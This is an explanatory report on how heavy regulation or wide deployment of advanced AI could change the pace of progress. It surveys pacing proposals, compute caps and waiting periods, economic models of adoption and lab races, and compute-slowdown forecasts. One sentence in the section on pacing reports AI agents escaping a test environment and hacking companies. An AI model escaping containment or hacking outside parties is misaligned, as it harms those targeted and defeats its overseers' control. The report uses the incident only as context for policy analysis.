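# Regulation and widespread deployment as two futures for advanced AI, and how each could change the pace of progress

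## The two futures and the different meanings of pace

Governments, AI companies and the public disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence should grow more capable and how freely it should spread. Much of the disagreement is about two imagined futures. One is heavy regulation, in which binding rules can stop, delay or cap the building or release of advanced AI through licences, limits on computing power, mandatory waiting periods or bans. The other is widespread deployment, or diffusion, in which AI systems spread to many users, firms and countries with few rules specific to AI. Ordinary law still applies under widespread deployment, so a bank that uses a model to make loan decisions must obey lending law.

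These are the ends of a range, and politicians have made proposals close to both. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the US legislators Sanders and Casar, would forbid developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has review processes running. Near the other end, supporters of preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, tried in 2025 to stop US states from regulating AI without passing a federal AI law instead. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei recalls this in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many proposals fall in between. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has suggested disclosure duties and outside evaluation for only a handful of very large developers. According to The Decoder, these would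 cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic in a training run) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### From the pause letter to pacing

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued instead, in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, that companies large and small should build AI as fast as they can. A loose online movement called "effective accelerationism" took a similar position.

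By 2026 the debate had moved from pausing to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability (that of the most capable models) without necessarily stopping it or limiting the use of existing models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak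 to learn much from, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with him.

### Four speeds

"Slowing AI down" can refer to at least four different speeds, and a rule that changes one may leave the others alone.

Advocates of pacing worry most about how fast capability grows inside the laboratories, which outsiders mostly see through released models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index, and on that index the best released models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with confidential data from Anthropic and found that the company's benchmark scores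 had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed. METR's result covers one company and only well-specified tasks of the kind benchmarks can score, but it is a good reason not to judge the laboratories' internal pace by their public releases.

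The time between the end of a model's training and its public release is a separate measure of pace. When METR published in November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Amodei has said that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June of that year, a delay recounted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post. Capability keeps advancing during such a gap because the developer can use the model for its own research while nobody else has it.

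Pace can also mean how fast the price of access falls, which can happen without any advance at the frontier. Epoch AI's index gives a rough sense of that speed. OpenAI's o3 set the record in April 2025 with a score of 147.1. Eleven months later, in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Nano, one of the small, cheap models that OpenAI sells alongside its flagships, scored 146.3, close enough that the margins of error overlap.

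Adoption by users and firms is slower and much less regular. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divide the process by which AI moves from the laboratory to affecting society into four stages: developers build models, developers turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Their best example is reasoning models, which hardly anyone used for nearly a year after their first release, until GPT-5 began to switch users to them automatically, a product design decision that changed the behaviour of millions of people.

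### What makes models more capable

Five inputs affect the pace of AI progress: compute (the computing power developers use to train, test and run models), algorithms, researchers, data, and the help existing AI gives to research. The index has risen more than twice as fast with reasoning models as without them, which shows how much a change of method can speed up progress.

Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training happens before release and sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer a customer or carry out a task. The distinction matters for regulation because a limit that counts only training compute misses other sources of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the capabilities of powerful systems increasingly come from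 the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. AI agents that do research also run on inference.

AI models' contribution to AI research is the newest input and the hardest to measure. An August 2026 report by the think tank IFP splits this research into software engineering, where models write the code for experiments, and research taste, which is judging which experiments are worth running. The evidence is fairly strong for engineering. Models' time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that they complete at a stated success rate, has doubled about every seven months. The evidence for taste is thinner, though in one open-ended safety project Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that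 METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, a figure METR calls uncertain, and is confident that faster growth of training compute was not the cause.

In informal polls and interviews about Anthropic's newest and strongest internal model, staff with access to it estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The 1.9 figure is for a year of benchmark growth, so the ratio between the two isn't meaningful. Recursive self-improvement would occur if models built better models, which in turn sped up the next round. IFP says this could be held back if data runs short, or if gains in checkable fields such as mathematics don't carry over to messier work.

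Capability also spreads between developers through open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires many of those outputs but no access to the other model's parameters.

### Which rule acts on which speed

The table gives the speed that each type of rule touches first.

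| Lever | What it restricts | Speed it acts on first |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Training or releasing a model without permission | Capability growth if training needs the licence; time to release if only release does |
| Compute cap | The size of training runs, or the total stock of chips | Capability growth |
| Waiting period | The use of a new model for capability research | Capability growth, through AI's own help |
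| Testing before release | Release of a model that has not passed | Time from training to release |
| Liability | Nothing in advance; developers pay for harm afterwards | Time to release, then price |
| Export control | Foreign sales of chips, chip-making equipment or models | Capability growth abroad |
| Limits on use | What users and firms may do with a model | Adoption |

The waiting period is the newest of these and the most narrowly aimed. Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, and Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. A rule of this kind does not stop the developer from selling the new model to the public on the first day of the wait, so it can slow research without affecting customers. How much it slows research depends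 on how much of that research AI does and on who decides which projects count as safety work, which under Anthropic's version is Anthropic itself.

Laws sometimes affect AI progress in ways their designers did not intend. Export controls normally slow AI development in rival countries by keeping advanced chips from them. But according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to temporarily delay the domestic release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. Privacy law has had a similar effect in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* traces delayed and missing releases to data protection rules and finds no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any. However, the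 Act's provisions on general-purpose models were in force for only ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

Compute limits are blunt because the same chips can serve both training and inference. The bill described in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) would ban all construction of new AI data centres. IFP objects that this would slow AI research and deny everyone else new capacity to use AI.

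Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the claim, made by advocates of limits on use, that such limits spare developers. Compliance costs deter customers, and fewer customers means a weaker reason to build, so a rule on users can burden model development too. Advocates of rules on models argue that burdening a few developers frees everybody downstream to deploy as they like. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules on models become outdated quickly, since a threshold fixed in training compute may soon fail to identify the dangerous systems. They would regulate the large companies as entities, much as US law does in banking and insurance.

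### How wide use could feed back into capability

If use had no effect on research, a government could choose its policy on each separately. But use might affect research in five ways, not all in the same direction.

Revenue is the most obvious. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, most of it from other companies that built its models into their own products. Anthropic was still losing money, but its sales helped persuade investors to cover the rest of its research costs.

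Developers compete for customers, so one that slows down alone risks losing them to one that does not. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each still has a reason to keep going. Amodei concedes a version of the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

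Wide access makes copying easier as well, because every paying customer receives outputs that can be used to train another model through distillation. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Copying certainly speeds up the followers. It could slow the leaders down or speed them up, since a short lead earns them less money but also gives them a reason to work faster.

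Developers can also learn from use, since failed requests and users' corrections show them what to fix and can become training data. This mechanism is plausible, but outsiders have little data to measure it with.

The remaining route works in the opposite direction, because a surge in use can divert computing power from research to serving customers. Wide deployment may therefore slow progress at the frontier over a few months, while the stock of chips is more or less fixed. Over a few years, the revenue buys more chips, and deployment may speed up progress instead.

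### Why the two futures are not opposites

A government can restrict the development of new models while allowing the use of existing ones, or do the reverse.

| | Government allows or speeds use of existing models | Government restricts use or release |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restricts development of new models** | The "AI summer" of the 2023 letter; IFP's version of pacing | A ban on new data centres, with strict limits on use |
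| **Government leaves development free** | Preemption of state laws with no federal law | Blocked releases or strict limits on use, with no rule on training |

The usual contrast does not hold in the top left cell. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted to halt the largest training runs, but they said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Under IFP's proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a laboratory crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into inference, new applications or safety research. IFP expects that capability might still improve much faster under this regime than it did in 2026. The proposal is a form of restriction,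 but a much milder one than the Sanders and Casar bill.

The bottom right cell gets less attention. If a government blocks release but not training, the laboratories keep using their best models for internal research while the public sees progress stall. IFP counts a widening gap between internal and public models among the serious risks of automated research, because it could concentrate power in one company.

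Countries can also change cells quickly. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, which puts the United States in the bottom left for most purposes. According to Lieu, the same administration used an export law to move two of the world's most capable models into the bottom right temporarily.

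## Economic theory on how fast a risky technology should advance

A government that has chosen its cell in that table still has to decide how fast AI should advance. Some economists study how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and others study how fast rival laboratories will develop it if nobody restrains them. Nobody has measured AI's worst harms, so the key numbers in their models are assumptions. The models are still useful because they show which beliefs about AI lead to slower or faster progress.

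### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors. Each starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm, called a disaster in the paper, begins at an unknown date. Sectors that have switched by then suffer damage for as long as they keep using the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, since a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

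As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none will come. In the paper's numerical example, they start with a 20% chance of disaster, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. At each date, a planner compares the extra output from switching a sector now with the expected cost of being unable to undo the switch. That cost is the chance that disaster arrives, times the chance that the sector is stuck, times the discounted value of the damage and lost output. Switching becomes worthwhile earlier in sectors with little potential for damage than in dangerous ones, so the best path is gradual and usually starts slowly.

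Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the damage in a disaster exceeds everything a technology produces, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly after an initial period. Faster improvement makes the damage grow faster too, and a sector that cannot switch back remains exposed to it. Faster improvement also pushes more of the technology's total benefit into the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses relatively little of that benefit. In their example, the old technology grows at 2% a year and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

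Those long waits depend heavily on the assumed 20 years. If a coming disaster took two years on average to arrive instead, the same equations would give full adoption in about 12 years at the 2.6% growth rate. The result about growth also reverses if damage is smaller than the technology's output. Society would then want the technology eventually even after a disaster, so faster improvement calls for faster adoption. Two people who agree on how fast AI is improving can therefore disagree on whether that is a reason to adopt it faster or slower, depending on how bad they think the worst harms are.

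In this model, private firms adopt too early because they count only their own share of the damage. A tax that differs by sector would correct this exactly, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the harms. A cruder remedy is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely and make the others wait until a set date. This would limit use without restricting the training of new models.

### Learning from use

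Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger by waiting, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. His model has two periods, and society can discover harm only if people use AI. The chance of discovering it equals the scale of adoption, so full adoption reveals with certainty whether AI is harmful.

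Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 40% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. The planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. If the planner can't learn from using AI, it should not adopt it, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. If the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, the planner still expects to lose 0.2 in that period, but has a 60% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining a benefit worth 0.9 in the second. That adds an expected 0.54, which exceeds the loss, so the planner should try AI at full scale. This result depends on the planner being able to drop AI if it proves harmful.

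If adoption is permanent, the same planner should not adopt at all. At a 35% chance of harm the best choice is a partial trial, at a little under half scale, although without learning it would be zero. At 30% it is about 59%, although without learning it would be full adoption. Permanence therefore makes an optimist more cautious, while a moderate pessimist still has a reason to experiment. Gans's general results, compared with a planner who cannot learn, are these:

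| How harm comes to light | Planner can reverse adoption | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist who is not too pessimistic |
| In laboratory tests, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman partly on a factual question, which is how well laboratory tests predict the effects of AI. Such tests work well for medicines and building materials, but Gans thinks they can mislead in both directions when people adapt to AI. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and then change behaviour more broadly once it is in use. AI in schools may look harmful in a test because it demotivates students, although over time it could give them new and more personal ways to learn. Gans has in mind serious but recoverable harms,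 namely job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument does not support deploying a system to find out whether it will cause a catastrophe, because nobody could act on the result. It also supports spreading existing models better than it supports training much stronger ones.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

In practice, society learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this with a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up. The technology is either good for society, in which case more of it is always better, or bad, in which case more is always worse. No step can be undone. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know what else the firm has learned. The firm is also biased towards risk, either because it captures more of the gains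 than society does or because it bears less of the harm.

The regulator could use taxes, subsidies or hard limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a rule they call an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator revises the cap as it learns, following the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap, which it may not exceed.

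The first theorem is that no rule gives society a better guaranteed result in the worst case than the adaptive speed limit, whatever the firm may be learning and however strong its bias. The intuition is that a firm moving slower than the cap must have seen some reason to wait. Since the firm is more eager than society to advance, a reason good enough to hold it back is good enough for society too. The regulator therefore does not need to tax the firm below the cap or push it up to the cap. A regulator may also announce a rule and later be tempted to switch to another that would serve it better. The second theorem, which requires a finite number of technology levels, is that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and never creates this temptation.

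An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), helps explain why a hard limit does better than a tax. It models a firm that learns about its technology only by developing it. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A tax on each unit of research can fail badly in this situation, but a quota does not, because it stops the firm however optimistic it is.

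This supports a cap that changes over time rather than a fixed waiting period of 60 or 90 days. The cap need not be low, since a regulator who thought the technology was probably good would set a high one. The model assumes a single firm, with no rivals at home or abroad, and a regulator who can enforce the cap.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) models AI as raising economic growth but carrying a small chance of causing human extinction, a harm nobody could learn from. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's summary, whether society should use AI in this model depends crucially on risk aversion, which is closely tied to how quickly the value of extra consumption declines, and on whether the value of consumption has an upper limit.

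Suppose, as a simplification, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, that each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping for good and keeping the gains.

If each doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the best choice is about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. In this second case, no amount of extra consumption can make a year of life worth more than about a sixth above its value today, which is too little to justify much risk. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both cases, so people who agree completely about what AI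 will do, but differ on how much extra consumption is worth, would still disagree widely about how long to use it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) treats spending to reduce the danger as a separate choice from how fast to advance. At a commonly used value of life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he tries, society can justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if it places no value on future generations. The right amount depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

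### Why laboratories race

In all of these models, one planner or regulator controls the speed. The modern literature on AI races starts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It shows how the value of arriving first can lead developers to neglect safety. In its model, each developer makes a single decision and cannot react to the others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models one-time decisions. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects a loss from achieving AGI. In the University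 of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win.

The critical number also matters for limits on compute. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. A compute cap in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier.

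Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

The outcome depends on the size of this risk. Suppose the top speed is 1, safety advances at half that speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the risk along the racing path is equivalent to a constant hazard below 0.5, firms that start tied at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, so the firms may end up in either. Faster progress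 in safety lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier.

In the middle range, both firms prefer to pace and each will do so if it expects the other to follow, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Credible information about a rival might then be enough for both to pace, without government penalties for racing.

Limited information is currently a weak point for pacing, because laboratories often have finished models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger secret lead before its rival can react. At moderate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, but when the risk is high enough, it holds however long the delay is.

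A larger risk makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but David Tan finds the reverse in a race where firms choose when to deploy. If either firm's deployment can ruin both, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when each firm compares going first with letting its rival go first. A greater danger then widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss. The results seem to differ because a firm that holds back in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes the world safer when it is the leader and its rival stays behind, while in Tan's model the rival is about to take the same risk anyway.

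### How much a common rule could slow development

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a numerical model of a race between three laboratories during a "takeoff". The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, so the model's timeline does not start today. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

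With the numbers he uses, capability F rises from 0 to 1 according to

growth of capability = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where x is the research share, K is the laboratory's compute and φ(F) is the productivity of research. Productivity rises tenfold during the takeoff because better models help to build their successors. The square root means that a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed. Compute itself doubles every six months.

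From this Gan derives how long the takeoff lasts. With T in months and x in percent, the formula is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

With a research share of 50%, the equation gives an arrival time of 18 months. If a laboratory halves its share to 25%, the square root becomes 1.414. The last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 1 + 2.586 = 3.586 and T is 22.1 months, a delay of about four months. With a fixed stock of compute, the same cut would delay arrival by about 7.5 months, from 18 months to about 25.5. The delay is shorter when compute is growing because a slower laboratory reaches each stage later, when it has more chips.

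The danger follows a separate equation:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it accumulates month by month. k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. Delay can therefore raise the total risk if safety research achieves little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who similarly show that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous.

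A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all three. When one laboratory speeds up, it increases the danger to all three but considers only the risk to its own stake, about a third of the total. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. A one-year lead multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

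Gan expresses the result as the reduction in total hazard that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3% a month, of which 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the others and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that sets the same share for every laboratory to maximise their combined value, the required reduction is only 0.25% a month.

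| Arrangement | Compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One laboratory cuts to 0.06%, two respond freely | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 months | 57% |

The 69-month takeoff results from an extreme policy in which laboratories cut capability research to less than a hundredth of its racing share while their compute keeps doubling, growing almost 3,000-fold. Gan assumes this growth. Investors probably would not fund it while capability advanced so slowly, although slower growth in compute would lengthen the takeoff further. The policy in the third row is closer to what a government might accept if it feared a foreign rival, but the risk is still close to 50%.

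One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Even if that laboratory almost stops, its rivals finish only about two months later than they would have in a full race. Commitments are more promising in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, where rivals slow down when one firm credibly promises to be cautious. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory has at stake anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His own numbers fall exactly on the boundary between the two cases, so a small act of restraint doesn't change rivals' pace.

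Rules that cover only safety work also lose part of their effect because laboratories respond by doing more capability research. If every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, laboratories raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the research share. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

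### Why publishing everything would slow the race

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. In his model, the effect of publishing on incentives outweighs the usual tendency of shared discoveries to speed up research.

If every finding reaches everybody immediately, all three laboratories advance together and none can get ahead, so research no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each discovery also brings every laboratory's arrival closer by the same small amount and raises the danger in the same proportion. A laboratory deciding how much research to do therefore weighs an earlier arrival against the full danger that comes with it, as under the common rule. Removing the prize alone would cut research to 0.33% of compute, and full publication cuts it to 0.06%.

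Real open releases fall short of this ideal. A laboratory that publishes after a few months keeps a head start until then, which restores part of the contest. It can also keep some research private, and an open-weight release usually reveals the finished model but not everything its developer learned in building it. Gan's economic model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what domestic laboratories publish. It also treats catastrophe as the result of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, so it does not count the danger that criminals or terrorists misuse a published system. His analysis explains well why secrecy encourages racing, but it is weak evidence that releasing today's AI models would slow anyone down.

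### Which results depend on the assumed numbers

Gan's main inputs are judgments and assumptions, not estimates from data. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 69-month figure follows from these inputs.

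The broad contrast between racing and a common rule remains when several assumptions change. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The claim that the prize explains most of the racing is less secure, because the prize's share depends on the order of the calculation and the assumed level of risk. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger that its own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%.

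The model cannot be fitted if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories put the assumed 50% of their compute into capability research. With the contest at its original strength, they put in 95%, the most the model allows. The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because impatience and disregard for the danger to others are then enough to push laboratories past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, which would be below that threshold. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than theirs because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed.

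The most important unknown is how much a month of research improves safety. If it brings no improvement, delay only adds exposure in this model, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this effect.

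## Simulations of limits on compute and AI-assisted research

Gan's economic model assumes a length for an unrestrained takeoff. Other researchers start from measured trends in compute and capability and work out how much a particular limit would slow them. The delays they estimate range from a few days to several years. They simulate very different rules and disagree about what AI research needs most.

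### Time horizon in proportion to compute

The simplest of these models, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), starts from two trends. METR's time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did the compute that developers such as OpenAI used for research and development, which includes both training runs and the experiments that come before them.

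Their first equation links capability to its inputs:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling C, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ measures how much adding compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation does not include human or AI researchers.

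Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute pushes this rate up, and every past improvement pulls it down. The rate settles where the two forces balance:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, algorithms would improve half as fast as experimental compute grows. Because compute has grown so quickly, their rate of improvement moves halfway to this steady state within months, so Whitfill and his co-authors ignore the transition.

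The time horizon then grows at the combined rate of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the whole model reduces to one line:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research and development compute

The number c is constant because both growth rates were constant in the data. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The two trends alone could not establish that one causes the other, since spending and staff numbers were rising over the same years. The causal claim depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress.

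Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so only compute varies within a family. The model predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with the same slope in both families. One shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened at higher levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which wastes compute on some of them. After a correction for this, the figure rose to 94.9%. This is decent evidence for the first equation, although it comes from only two families. The test did not cover the second equation, which is more disputable.

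One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

This forecast includes no regulation. Compute growth slows because the company expects it to, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Investors want to see returns from one generation of data centres before paying for the next, and each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. Some of the growth a compute cap would forbid might therefore not have happened anyway.

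### A worked example, and what newer measurements do to it

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the same increase takes 103 months.

The doubling time has since become harder to determine. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for recent models was much shorter.

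| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Months from 1 to 167 hours | Months if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (rounded to 7 months) | 52 | 103 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 32 | 63 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 21 | 43 |

Halving the growth of compute doubles the time needed to reach a time horizon of 167 hours, so the same rule causes a shorter delay if the trend is faster. Models also have less far to go than before. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, which is five doublings short of 167.

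These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

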